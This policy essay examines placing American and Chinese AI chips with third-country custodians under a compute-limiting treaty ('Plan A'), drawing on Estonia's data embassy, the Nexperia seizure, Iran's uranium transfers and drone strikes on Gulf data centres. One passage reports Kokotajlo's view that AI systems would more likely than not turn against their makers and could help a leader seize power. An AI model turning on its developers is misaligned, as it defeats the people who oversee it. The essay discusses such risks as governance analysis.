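If the United States and China sent most of their chips abroad, the host governments would gain much of the control that the owners gave up. The hosts could promise by treaty not to use it, but the strength of that promise would depend on the law governing foreign data centres and on how governments behave when valuable foreign property is within their reach. The hosts would also need to be able to defend the sites against others, which became a practical concern in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

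### Territorial and national jurisdiction

A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, including inside a foreign company's building. Its courts can order a data centre's operator to hand over data, its parliament can change the rules the operator must follow, and its police can enforce both.

The operator's home state can also have legal power over the site, because governments may regulate their own citizens and companies abroad. The United States and China have both passed laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever the companies store it.

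A government has a weaker hold on chips its companies operate abroad than the host state does. It may give orders to those companies, but it may not send officials to enforce them on the host's territory without the host's consent. It has to put pressure on the company at home and rely on the company's access to the machines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a legal claim from actual control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the governments.

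An operator can cut off service remotely. In 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from cloud services that the unit was reportedly using in the Netherlands, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The operator's home government can use the same kind of access. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its most capable models, and the order briefly took the models offline worldwide, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026).

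This kind of hold weakens once a host seizes the building, because the host can cut the cables that carry the operator's commands. The operator's home government can then withhold engineers and software updates, but it cannot switch off the chips unless they need regular permission from outside to keep working.

### The study of 775 projects outside the United States

To find out how often a foreign government could have this kind of hold, Richardson and colleagues searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries. They used an AI search tool with a standard question and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, with a combined investment value of $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Since few projects publish their chip counts, they used investment value as a rough measure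 of computing capacity.

| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country, if not China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Any other country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate 48 per cent of the total by value, and about three-quarters of the part with a known operator. Richardson and colleagues combine the 48 per cent with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. On that basis, the US government could have a legal claim over about 76 per cent of the world's capacity (54 per cent plus 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent).

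These figures are rough. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals of May 2025, and China probably has many unpublicised sites. Some of the planned projects will never open. But these errors would have to be very large to change the general picture.

Placing a data centre abroad does not by itself remove it from American control, since Washington could order an American operator to start a prohibited run there. An operator from a third country would be less exposed to such an order, but there are few candidates. Companies from outside the United States, China and the host country ran 12 per cent of the projects, which made up almost none of the total value. An international custodian would probably have to train its own staff or hire an American or Chinese company at first.

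### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A host can give up part of its territorial jurisdiction by treaty. Estonia, which borders Russia, stores copies of important state records in Luxembourg so that its government can keep working if it loses the originals. The two countries signed the agreement on 20 June 2017, and its text is in the bill put to Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017).

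The agreement makes three things inviolable or immune:

- **The premises.** Luxembourg's authorities may not search or requisition them, and no official may enter without Estonia's approval. In a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures, the agreement presumes that approval.
- **The equipment.** Servers and licences that Estonia installs are Estonian state property and immune from every form of legal process.
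- **The data.** Everything stored there has the status of Estonian state archives, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict communications with the site.

Luxembourg must also give the premises the same protection as its own, which means meeting NATO's standards of physical security, according to the explanatory notes to the bill. Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg may then hand the equipment only to Estonia's representative.

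The site is called a data embassy, but it is not legally an embassy. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects embassies, inspired the wording but does not apply. Laura Kask, a legal expert quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, explained that Estonia did not want to be the first to test in court whether the convention covered a server room. The protection therefore depends entirely on the bilateral treaty, and another country would have to negotiate its own. Monaco did so and opened an "e-embassy" in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

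### Immunity for a large commercial cluster

As it stands, Estonia's treaty would not cover a large commercial cluster. The immunity applies to equipment owned by the Estonian state, but companies own most AI chips. The treaty gives no immunity to people, so the host could arrest or question the engineers a large site needs every day. Estonia's project is also much smaller than a commercial cluster. According to e-Estonia (2020), Estonia planned to back up ten sets of records in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government.

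In April 2025 Saudi Arabia invited comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of protected site. A private hub would serve one foreign government under that government's own law, and its appointed staff would have legal immunity, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*. In an extended hub, an authorised company could serve itself or its customers under a foreign country's law. In a virtual hub, a local provider would run the site, but a foreign state would have jurisdiction over the customers' data. The first two would need a treaty with Saudi Arabia, according to the consultancy DGA Group. The extended hub is the best existing model for a commercial AI cluster, though Saudi Arabia wrote the draft to attract business, not to enforce a limit on training.

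A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign countries apply their own laws to approved cloud services on Bahraini soil, according to ComplexDiscovery. A national law is weaker than a treaty because parliament can repeal it without breaking a promise to another state.

Immunity would also make a compute cap harder to enforce. If China had an inviolable data centre in Canada, with encrypted communications that nobody could restrict, Canadian officials and foreign inspectors would need China's permission to enter. China could then train whatever it liked there. An agreement on AI chips would have to protect the site against the host while keeping it open to inspectors, as the agreement for the fuel bank in Kazakhstan does by letting IAEA staff in at any time.

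The remedies would also be too slow. Under the Luxembourg agreement, a party that wants arbitration may have to wait three months before it can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint missing arbitrators. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

### The Dutch government and Nexperia

In 2025 the Netherlands intervened in a foreign-owned company so forcefully that the owner lost control, even though the country would be on most lists of reliable hosts. It has strong courts, is a founding partner in Urenco and depends on foreign trade.

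The company was Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen that makes simple components for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech had bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used since. According to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government believed that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, and feared that Europe would lose access to the company's products in an emergency.

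Separately, some of Nexperia's board members went to the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam that handles company disputes. In October the court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who is also Wingtech's controlling shareholder, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

China retaliated by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants and subcontractors, which assembled and tested the company's chips. The ban caused a shortage that disrupted car production around the world, according to the law firm CMS. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, after it had been in force for 50 days. The suspension followed meetings with the Chinese authorities and steps by China to restore the supply of chips.

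The suspension did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, because the court's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept the administrator in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says that nobody has expropriated the shares, which still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary, although Wingtech cannot vote with them.

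The dispute has since grown. Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan in May 2026 and announced in August that the court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 93 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, alleging that they set up a competing supply chain in China.

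On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to interfere, under threat of fines of up to €300 million, and let the officials it had appointed look for new investors. Wingtech calls their plans expropriation and argues that the ruling has no effect in China. The officials say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, which have in effect separated from the rest of the group (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

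The Nexperia case is only loosely comparable to a data centre under treaty protection, because Nexperia was an ordinary company without immunity and the Dutch government had specific complaints about its management. Immunities like Estonia's would have blocked both legal routes that the minister and the board members used.

The Dutch government intervened because it thought the owner was about to take something valuable out of the country. A host that had come to rely on a foreign data centre might react similarly when the owner tried to withdraw its chips, even if the host-state agreement allowed the withdrawal.

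China's leverage worked, but too slowly to protect a compute cap. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have performed 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP in the 50 days before the minister suspended the order. China used its control over Nexperia's Chinese plants to hurt customers worldwide, so the dependence that restrained the host also harmed many people with no part in the dispute.

The Dutch government also faced pressure from the United States. It was trying to get Nexperia exempted from an American rule that extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. A state hosting AI chips would face similar pressure, and its treatment of a Chinese owner might depend on what the United States could do to the host state.

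### Sending Iran's enriched uranium abroad

Governments have tried several times to put Iran's enriched uranium out of its reach by sending it to a third country. In the Tehran Declaration of 17 May 2010, Iran agreed with Brazil and Turkey to deposit 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in Turkey and receive 120 kilograms of fuel for a research reactor within a year. The uranium would remain Iranian property, and Iranian and IAEA observers could monitor it. Iran had never received any uranium from its stake in Eurodif and insisted on protection against being cheated again, so Turkey would have to return the deposit on request if the fuel did not arrive.

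The United States and its partners were not satisfied, because Iran had roughly twice as much low-enriched uranium by then and would have kept a large stock. It was also continuing to enrich some of its uranium to 20 per cent. The UN Security Council imposed new sanctions on 9 June 2010, with Brazil and Turkey voting against, and Iran never made the deposit.

A transfer did take place five years later, under the nuclear agreement of July 2015, which allowed Iran to keep only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. On 28 December a ship left for Russia with more than 11 tonnes, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, said the shipment had more than tripled the time Iran would need to make enough material for a weapon, which had been two to three months.

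The exchange avoided the main weakness of the Turkish plan, because Russia was not holding Iran's property and had no duty to return anything when relations broke down. After the United States left the agreement in May 2018, Iran could not ask for its old stock back and had to enrich more uranium, using centrifuges that the agreement had let it keep. It passed the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019 and began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021. An owner that sent its chips abroad but kept buying new ones could rebuild its stock in the same way.

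In June 2025 Russia offered to take Iranian uranium again, shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors have been unable to establish how much survived or where it is, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

A larger war began on 28 February 2026, and since the ceasefire of 8 April the reports have contradicted one another:

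| Date (2026) | Report |
|---|---|
| 5 June | An Iranian news agency denies that Iran has agreed to send uranium to a third country |
| 15 June | US Vice President JD Vance says a memorandum provides for destroying the stock with American and IAEA help |
| 31 October | A draft framework reportedly includes a possible transfer to a third country |
| 11 November | Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, rules out any transfer and says Iran has told Moscow so |

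Xinhua's *Iran dismisses uranium transfer claim* (2026) reports the June denial. Касьянов's *Вэнс сообщил о помощи США Ирану в уничтожении обогащенного урана* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports Vance's statement about US help in destroying Iran's enriched uranium. i24NEWS's *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (2026) describes the draft framework, with China and Russia as guarantors. As of mid-November, Iran's position was that it would not send away "a single atom" of enriched material.

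This history is better evidence about owners than about hosts. Turkey never received the uranium, and Russia had no need to misuse what it received because it had plenty of its own. Iran gave up most of its stock in 2015 as part of a deal that also lifted sanctions. It refused to do so after two wars, when its enemies wanted the uranium out of the country more than ever. If governments wait for a crisis before moving AI chips, the owner may refuse to release them, or nobody may know where all of them are.

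### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

Amazon divides each cloud region into separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. This backup failed because the attack disabled two of the three sites in the Emirates at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Several large banks, a payments company and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruption, according to NDTV. Service in the Emirates was still disrupted on 11 March. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone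 activity* (2026) reported a second interruption in Bahrain later that month. The digital rights group SMEX describes more damage there in April, with full repairs likely to take months.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attacks. Iranian state television said their purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security found no public evidence that any army was using these sites, and notes that an attacker must establish a target's role before striking it. A data centre becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If there is doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian.

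*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, considers it very unlikely that Iran knew what the machines were doing. It suggests other motives, such as disrupting daily life and damaging the Gulf states' reputation as neutral, peaceful places to invest. American ownership made the sites more attractive targets because American technology companies matter so much to the US stock market. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate campus in the Emirates but did not attack it, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

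Putting chips in a third country therefore does not keep them out of their owner's wars. The Emirates and Bahrain had not attacked Iran, though both host American forces, which makes them unusually exposed. A country without foreign bases might have been safer, but any country hosting American AI chips would have something America's enemies wanted to destroy, even if it had no other part in the conflict.

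The strikes also bear on Plan A, which relies on each power being able to destroy the other's data centres. Iran disabled two large sites with cheap drones, so even a much weaker state can make the threat technically credible. The political consequences are less encouraging because, according to Just Security's analysis, Iran's bombardment hit American property and also began an armed conflict with both host countries. To avoid the same result under Plan A, the hosts would have to consent to an attack beforehand.

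A damaged data centre doesn't undermine a compute cap, since no one can train a prohibited model on it, but its owner and customers bear the loss. Amazon's sites were part of a $5.3 billion investment in the region, and a blog post from Leeds Beckett University (2026) raises the question of whether any of the world's 2,660 investment agreements would provide compensation. For war damage, many such agreements entitle foreign investors only to the same treatment as local ones, unless the host's own forces took the property or needlessly destroyed it.

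### What a neutral host must do in wartime

The main rules on neutrality in land warfare are in the Fifth Hague Convention of 1907. Belligerents may not move troops or military supplies across neutral territory, and the neutral state must not let them. Belligerents also may not set up communications equipment there for their forces, or use equipment they installed before the war for purely military purposes. If the neutral state uses force to resist a violation, this does not count as a hostile act.

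The convention is less strict about commerce. A neutral state does not have to stop private companies from exporting weapons to a belligerent or letting one use their telegraph and telephone lines. Any restrictions it imposes must apply equally to both sides.

Nobody wrote these rules with data centres in mind. A commercial cluster that sold computing time to both sides would resemble a telephone company, and the host could probably leave it running. A cluster that the Pentagon had reserved for training military AI would look more like a prohibited military station. Most large data centres fall between these cases, and an outsider cannot see what they are computing. A neutral host would do best to exclude military work from the beginning and let inspectors from both sides confirm that none is taking place.

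If a neutral state cannot or will not stop one belligerent from using its territory, the other may claim a right to act there itself. The host could therefore lose its protection because of secret military work in a data centre, even if its government did not know about the work. An international custodian that accepted no military customers would reduce this danger.

Neutrality has not always stopped an invader, either. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 even though the great powers had guaranteed its neutrality in 1839. A belligerent that expected a decisive advantage from a stock of AI chips might decide that seizing them was worth breaking the law.

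### Hardening and air defence

A host could try to make the site hard to destroy. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming equipment and air defences, but warns that all are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. A Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars by most estimates, while a single Patriot interceptor costs several million.

Burying the chips would protect them better than it would protect the power and cooling equipment they depend on. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so even a bunker needs cooling equipment at the surface, as well as transformers and a grid connection. An attacker could stop the chips by destroying this equipment, without reaching the chips themselves. The chips would survive, preserving the owner's investment, and the site could resume work after repairs.

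Spreading chips over several sites also helps, but how far apart the sites need to be depends on the threat. Amazon's sites in the Emirates were far enough apart that a fire at one would not disable the others, but close enough for one country to attack them all at once. Protection against a hostile state would require sites in several countries, preferably ones that the same enemy would not attack at the same time.

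None of this protects the chips from the host. The host's forces would operate the air defences and guard the entrance, and after a seizure the walls would keep out anyone trying to stop the training. A custodian that expects the host to try to seize the chips would want a site strong enough to withstand drones but dependent on something outside the country.

### Safeguards that bind a host and safeguards that raise the cost

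A safeguard binds a host if the host cannot use the chips without something it does not control. Under other safeguards, the host can still use the chips but would lose money, reputation or time by doing so.

Immunities protect the chips only if the host wants to obey its treaties. In that case, they stop a minister, court or creditor from taking control by ordinary legal means, which is how Wingtech lost control. If a government has decided to break the agreement, immunities can only make seizure less attractive, by making the breach obvious and giving other states grounds to respond. They do not stop the chips from working after a seizure.

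Foreign staff would warn of a seizure and perhaps delay it, as at a jointly owned data centre, but the host could detain them and force them to work. Estonia's treaty gives staff no immunity, though the Saudi draft offers it for private hubs. Immunity would make detaining or coercing staff a clearer breach of law, but not physically harder. The staff should therefore not be the only people with the passwords, and it would be safer if they did not have every password.

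Dependence on spare parts makes it harder for a host to keep seized chips running for long, but the host could finish a 12-day training run before running short. The Nexperia case suggests that cutting off a supply chain can change a government's policy within weeks. Such pressure might help the owner recover the chips, but it would come too late to prevent the training run.

Of the four safeguards, only split keys could constrain a determined host. They would work like Plan A's codes, except that two or more parties outside the host country would each supply part of every code. After a seizure, these parties would stop sending codes, and the chips would stop when the last code expired. Each code would have to expire before the site could reach the training limit. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, that means within 2.8 hours at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and within 22 minutes at one with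 760,000. At the larger site, a brief network fault could therefore interrupt lawful work too.

The host would still have the hardware and could try to defeat the lock. If it found a flaw in the software, it might unlock every chip at once. If it had to alter each chip by hand, unlocking them would take longer. If each chip took one technician an hour, 500 technicians working eight hours a day would need 25 days to unlock 100,000 chips, although the host could start training on the first ones sooner. Split keys would restrain the host only until it defeated the lock, so the other governments would have to recover or destroy the chips before then.

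## Would the United States and China give up control?

A safeguard that stops a host from using seized chips, such as a key held in another country, also limits what the chips' owner can do with them. The United States and China would both have to accept that limit on chips they are trying to accumulate. American writing on data centres abroad mostly advises caution, and the United States would give up far more chips than China.

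### The case for keeping strategic computing at home

A country that puts its most valuable computers on foreign soil gives the host leverage over it. Brookings warns that a host could use this leverage in a diplomatic dispute or crisis, and that the owner could not easily move the computers because relocation is expensive. It compares the danger, with some reservations, to the world's dependence on chip factories in Taiwan. The United States might have to promise to defend any country that hosted its training clusters.

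In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) describe the power a country gains by hosting data centres. Its government can tax them, make their operators work with local partners, and regulate those operators more easily than companies that serve the country from abroad. The paper compares large hosts to the oil exporters in OPEC. Even a country with a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could do real harm by threatening to take that computing offline, because AI services can't be stockpiled like oil. An army that relied on foreign data centres might lose access during a crisis.

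Spies or disloyal employees could also copy a model's weights from a training site, and Brookings notes that even a close ally may have the legal power to demand data. A thief could smuggle out H100s, which are small enough to carry, though some other AI chips are much harder to steal.

Moving the chips out of a host country would be slow and expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. They also estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If a replacement building were ready and the move took three months, the owner would lose about $600 million in revenue. If work on a new building had not begun, a 24-month wait would cost up to $4.8 billion, and the chips would be two years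 older.

Custody would also weaken a tool of American foreign policy, Washington's power to decide which chips other countries may buy. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026). A custodian that gave all its members computing time under published rules would make such restrictions much less useful.

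Brookings and the Carnegie paper are about competition and national security, and neither discusses a treaty that limits training. Neither opposes foreign hosting in general. Brookings asks which work can go to which country and under what conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to build more with its allies, using Canada's hydroelectric power, northern Europe's cool climate and Australia's sunshine, because power shortages and local opposition are making it harder to build at home. They worry about depending on hosts that are not reliable partners.

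A treaty would change some of this reasoning. Custody is meant to stop owners from using their chips freely, which Brookings counts as a risk, but the United States would get a similar restriction on China in return. Stolen training methods would be worth less under Plan A, since companies would have to publish them anyway. But the host could have more leverage, because an owner that had promised not to keep large clusters at home would have no alternative if the host cut off its access.

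Choosing a host would also be harder. The United States would most readily trust an ally with its chips, but China would have little reason to accept an American ally as neutral. Plan A avoids this problem by dropping the requirement of neutrality.

### An unequal sacrifice

In May 2025, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters, China had 14 per cent and the European Union had less than 5 per cent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still used the American and Chinese figures in June 2026. Epoch AI's later figure of 71 per cent for five American companies measures ownership, so it includes chips those companies keep abroad.

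China's share has probably not grown much through its own manufacturing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1–4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, measured by computing power, and expect 1–2 per cent in 2026. Imports, smuggling and new construction elsewhere could still have changed the distribution.

How much each country gives up depends on the rule negotiators choose. The table applies the May 2025 shares to the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of that year, which gives the United States about 12 million and China about 2.2 million. It compares a rule that sends 90 per cent of each country's chips abroad with one that lets each country keep 3,200, few enough that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take a year.

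| | Both send 90% abroad | Both keep 3,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving the United States | 10.8 million | 12 million |
| Chips leaving China | 2 million | 2.2 million |
| American time to 10^26 FLOP with the remaining chips | 23 hours | 1 year |
| Chinese time to 10^26 FLOP with the remaining chips | 5 days | 1 year |

The United States would send away more than five times as many chips as China, whether both countries sent away the same percentage or accepted the same ceiling on chips kept at home. Equal percentages would preserve the American lead in chips held at home, so China would have good reason to object. An equal ceiling would remove that lead, and an American president would have to explain to Congress why the country with the most chips should keep no more at home than its rival.

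China would give up less computing capacity than the United States now, but more of the growth it hopes for. It has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014, and in 2024 it generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, believes that China's own chips are probably many years behind. A treaty that froze the stock of chips before they caught up would keep China in second place. Each government could therefore conclude that the deal favoured the other.

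### American chips in the Gulf

The existing practice closest to third-country custody is in the Gulf, where President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati company G42 owns Stargate UAE and agreed to build it, while OpenAI and the American software company Oracle agreed to operate it. Saudi Arabia's main partner in such projects is Humain, an AI company its sovereign wealth fund set up that month.

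The United States controls the supply of chips through export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Each allocation is equivalent to almost 90,000 H100s, at about 2.5 H100s per GB300, and could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days.

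The partners planned 1,000 megawatts for Stargate UAE and expected the first 200 in 2026. The war with Iran and the March drone strikes followed. The war disrupted the ports that handle building materials, and some developers changed their rules on working on site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance costs $5 million for $100 million of cover, 19 times what it did before. In August, Brookings was still discussing what would happen if the Gulf agreements were "realized".

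Before counting the effects of the war, the Carnegie paper ranked the Emirates first of ten countries for returns on an AI data centre. They were 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States, mainly because large projects there take only about 22 months. In the paper's scenarios, the Emirates fall 1.7 per cent behind the United States if a short war delays construction by six months, and drop to sixth place if a long war delays it by a year.

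The Gulf could not host most of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. Running continuously at 100 gigawatts, they would consume about 876 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

These arrangements amount to hosting by a partner, because the United States chose the hosts, licenses the chips and can refuse to send more. It also keeps legal power over the American operators, and its companies are the main users. China has no part in setting the conditions, and no international body decides who gets access.

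American policy tries to keep Chinese customers from using advanced chips abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to these chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A neutral custodian would have to serve both countries on equal terms.

The Gulf agreements show that the United States will send advanced chips abroad in return for money, electricity and influence, but not that it would let anyone else decide how to use them. The agreements are controversial even on American terms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the Gulf states, partly because those states have close ties to the Chinese government.

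### Why both governments might accept

Beijing worries that American companies could develop powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed, according to a contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina. This gives China an incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. The same contributor expects China to keep promoting AI agents, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead. Custody would require much larger concessions than such rules, but a government that expected to lose the race might consider it.

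The United States is ahead and might want to reach a deal while it still has the stronger bargaining position. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call its lead fragile because of limits on its electricity grid and local opposition to data centres. They conclude that democracies should try to stay ahead because a clear lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. An American government that agreed with them would keep its chips. A government would be more likely to trade them for restraint if it expected to lose the lead whatever it did.

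Kokotajlo bases his case for a deal more on the danger that AI poses to the country that builds it. In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who made them (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A nuclear arsenal is unlikely to explode by accident, and a president could not easily use one to become a dictator. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI could help a president do so, and that even Americans who do not care about China's interests would therefore have reasons to want limits at home.

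Kokotajlo's historical model is the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to allies whose staffs were in constant contact. They cooperated without much trust, and Soviet agents spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout. He expects Plan A to work similarly, with hundreds of officials on each side planning together every day.

The comparison supports close cooperation between rivals better than it supports custody. Neither ally gave up control of its own weapons. Both countries were at war with Germany, whereas governments still disagree about whether AI is an enemy. Their alliance broke down soon after the war, but Plan A would have to last for at least a decade. A serious AI accident might create a similar sense of common danger, but governments would then have to design the institutions and find the hosts quickly.

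Governments could begin with measures short of custody. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. The early measures he favours include chip tracking, whistleblower protections and a limit on the share of computing power that companies use for research, for example 20 per cent, with the rest serving customers. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. If he is wrong, the United States would give China time to catch up.

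Verification would be a fairly cheap next step. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. He estimates that monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. For a $4 billion site, that is $4 million to $40 million, far less than the $600 million in revenue that a three-month move could cost.

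Negotiators could apply a custody rule only to new chips. Owners replace chips and servers every three to six years, so if all new ones went to agreed sites abroad, most of the working stock would be there within about six years. Nobody would have to dismantle a running data centre. Companies would lose less revenue, and each government could see whether the hosts kept their promises before depending on them completely.

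The disadvantage, as with any partial transfer, is that both countries could break out quickly for most of that time. The early stages would build trust and test the hosts but provide little protection if trust failed.

### How likely is Plan A?

Plan A puts the chance of its proposal, or something like it, happening at 5–20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The estimate covers the whole package of verification, open research and slower development. A deal could count as "something like" Plan A without sending any chips to Mongolia or Canada, so the chance that governments will adopt foreign custody is presumably lower.

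Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse. Combined with the estimated chance of adoption, this implies a 4–17 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the odds of adoption at least once since the plan came out, according to Lawfare, which interviewed him for a podcast. The range of 5–20 per cent dates from the summer of 2026, so a different number in another account may reflect his view at another time.

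The 15 per cent figure cannot serve as an estimate of the risk that the deal collapses. A deal could collapse without causing a catastrophe, or it could last ten years and still end in one because regulators had approved a dangerous system.

Small annual risks add up over the decade that the plan needs. The table uses three invented values for the chance of collapse in any one year and combines them with the authors' range for adoption:

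| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of collapse within ten years | Chance that governments adopt the deal and it lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 4–16% |
| 5% | 40% | 3–12% |
| 10% | 65% | 2–7% |

The annual risk of failure would probably change over time. It might rise after an election or a crisis over Taiwan, and fall once inspectors and officials had worked together for several years. But even at 2 per cent a year, nearly one such deal in five would fail within ten years, so the plan's provisions for collapse matter almost as much as its rules for normal operation.

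### Where the talks between the two governments stand

The United States and China began formal talks on AI in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said the dialogue would be the first under the Trump administration. American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September alongside their trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

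Xi visited the White House on 24 September, and the two sides agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Bessent said the United States wanted to work with China on a channel for warning each other of risks and to compare methods of testing large models, according to a report by Phoenix Television's Chinese news site, 凤凰网 (2026), *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能*.

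Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work.

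The two countries' public positions differ in emphasis. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI always under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he had made a similar appeal in Washington while Trump resisted restrictions. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

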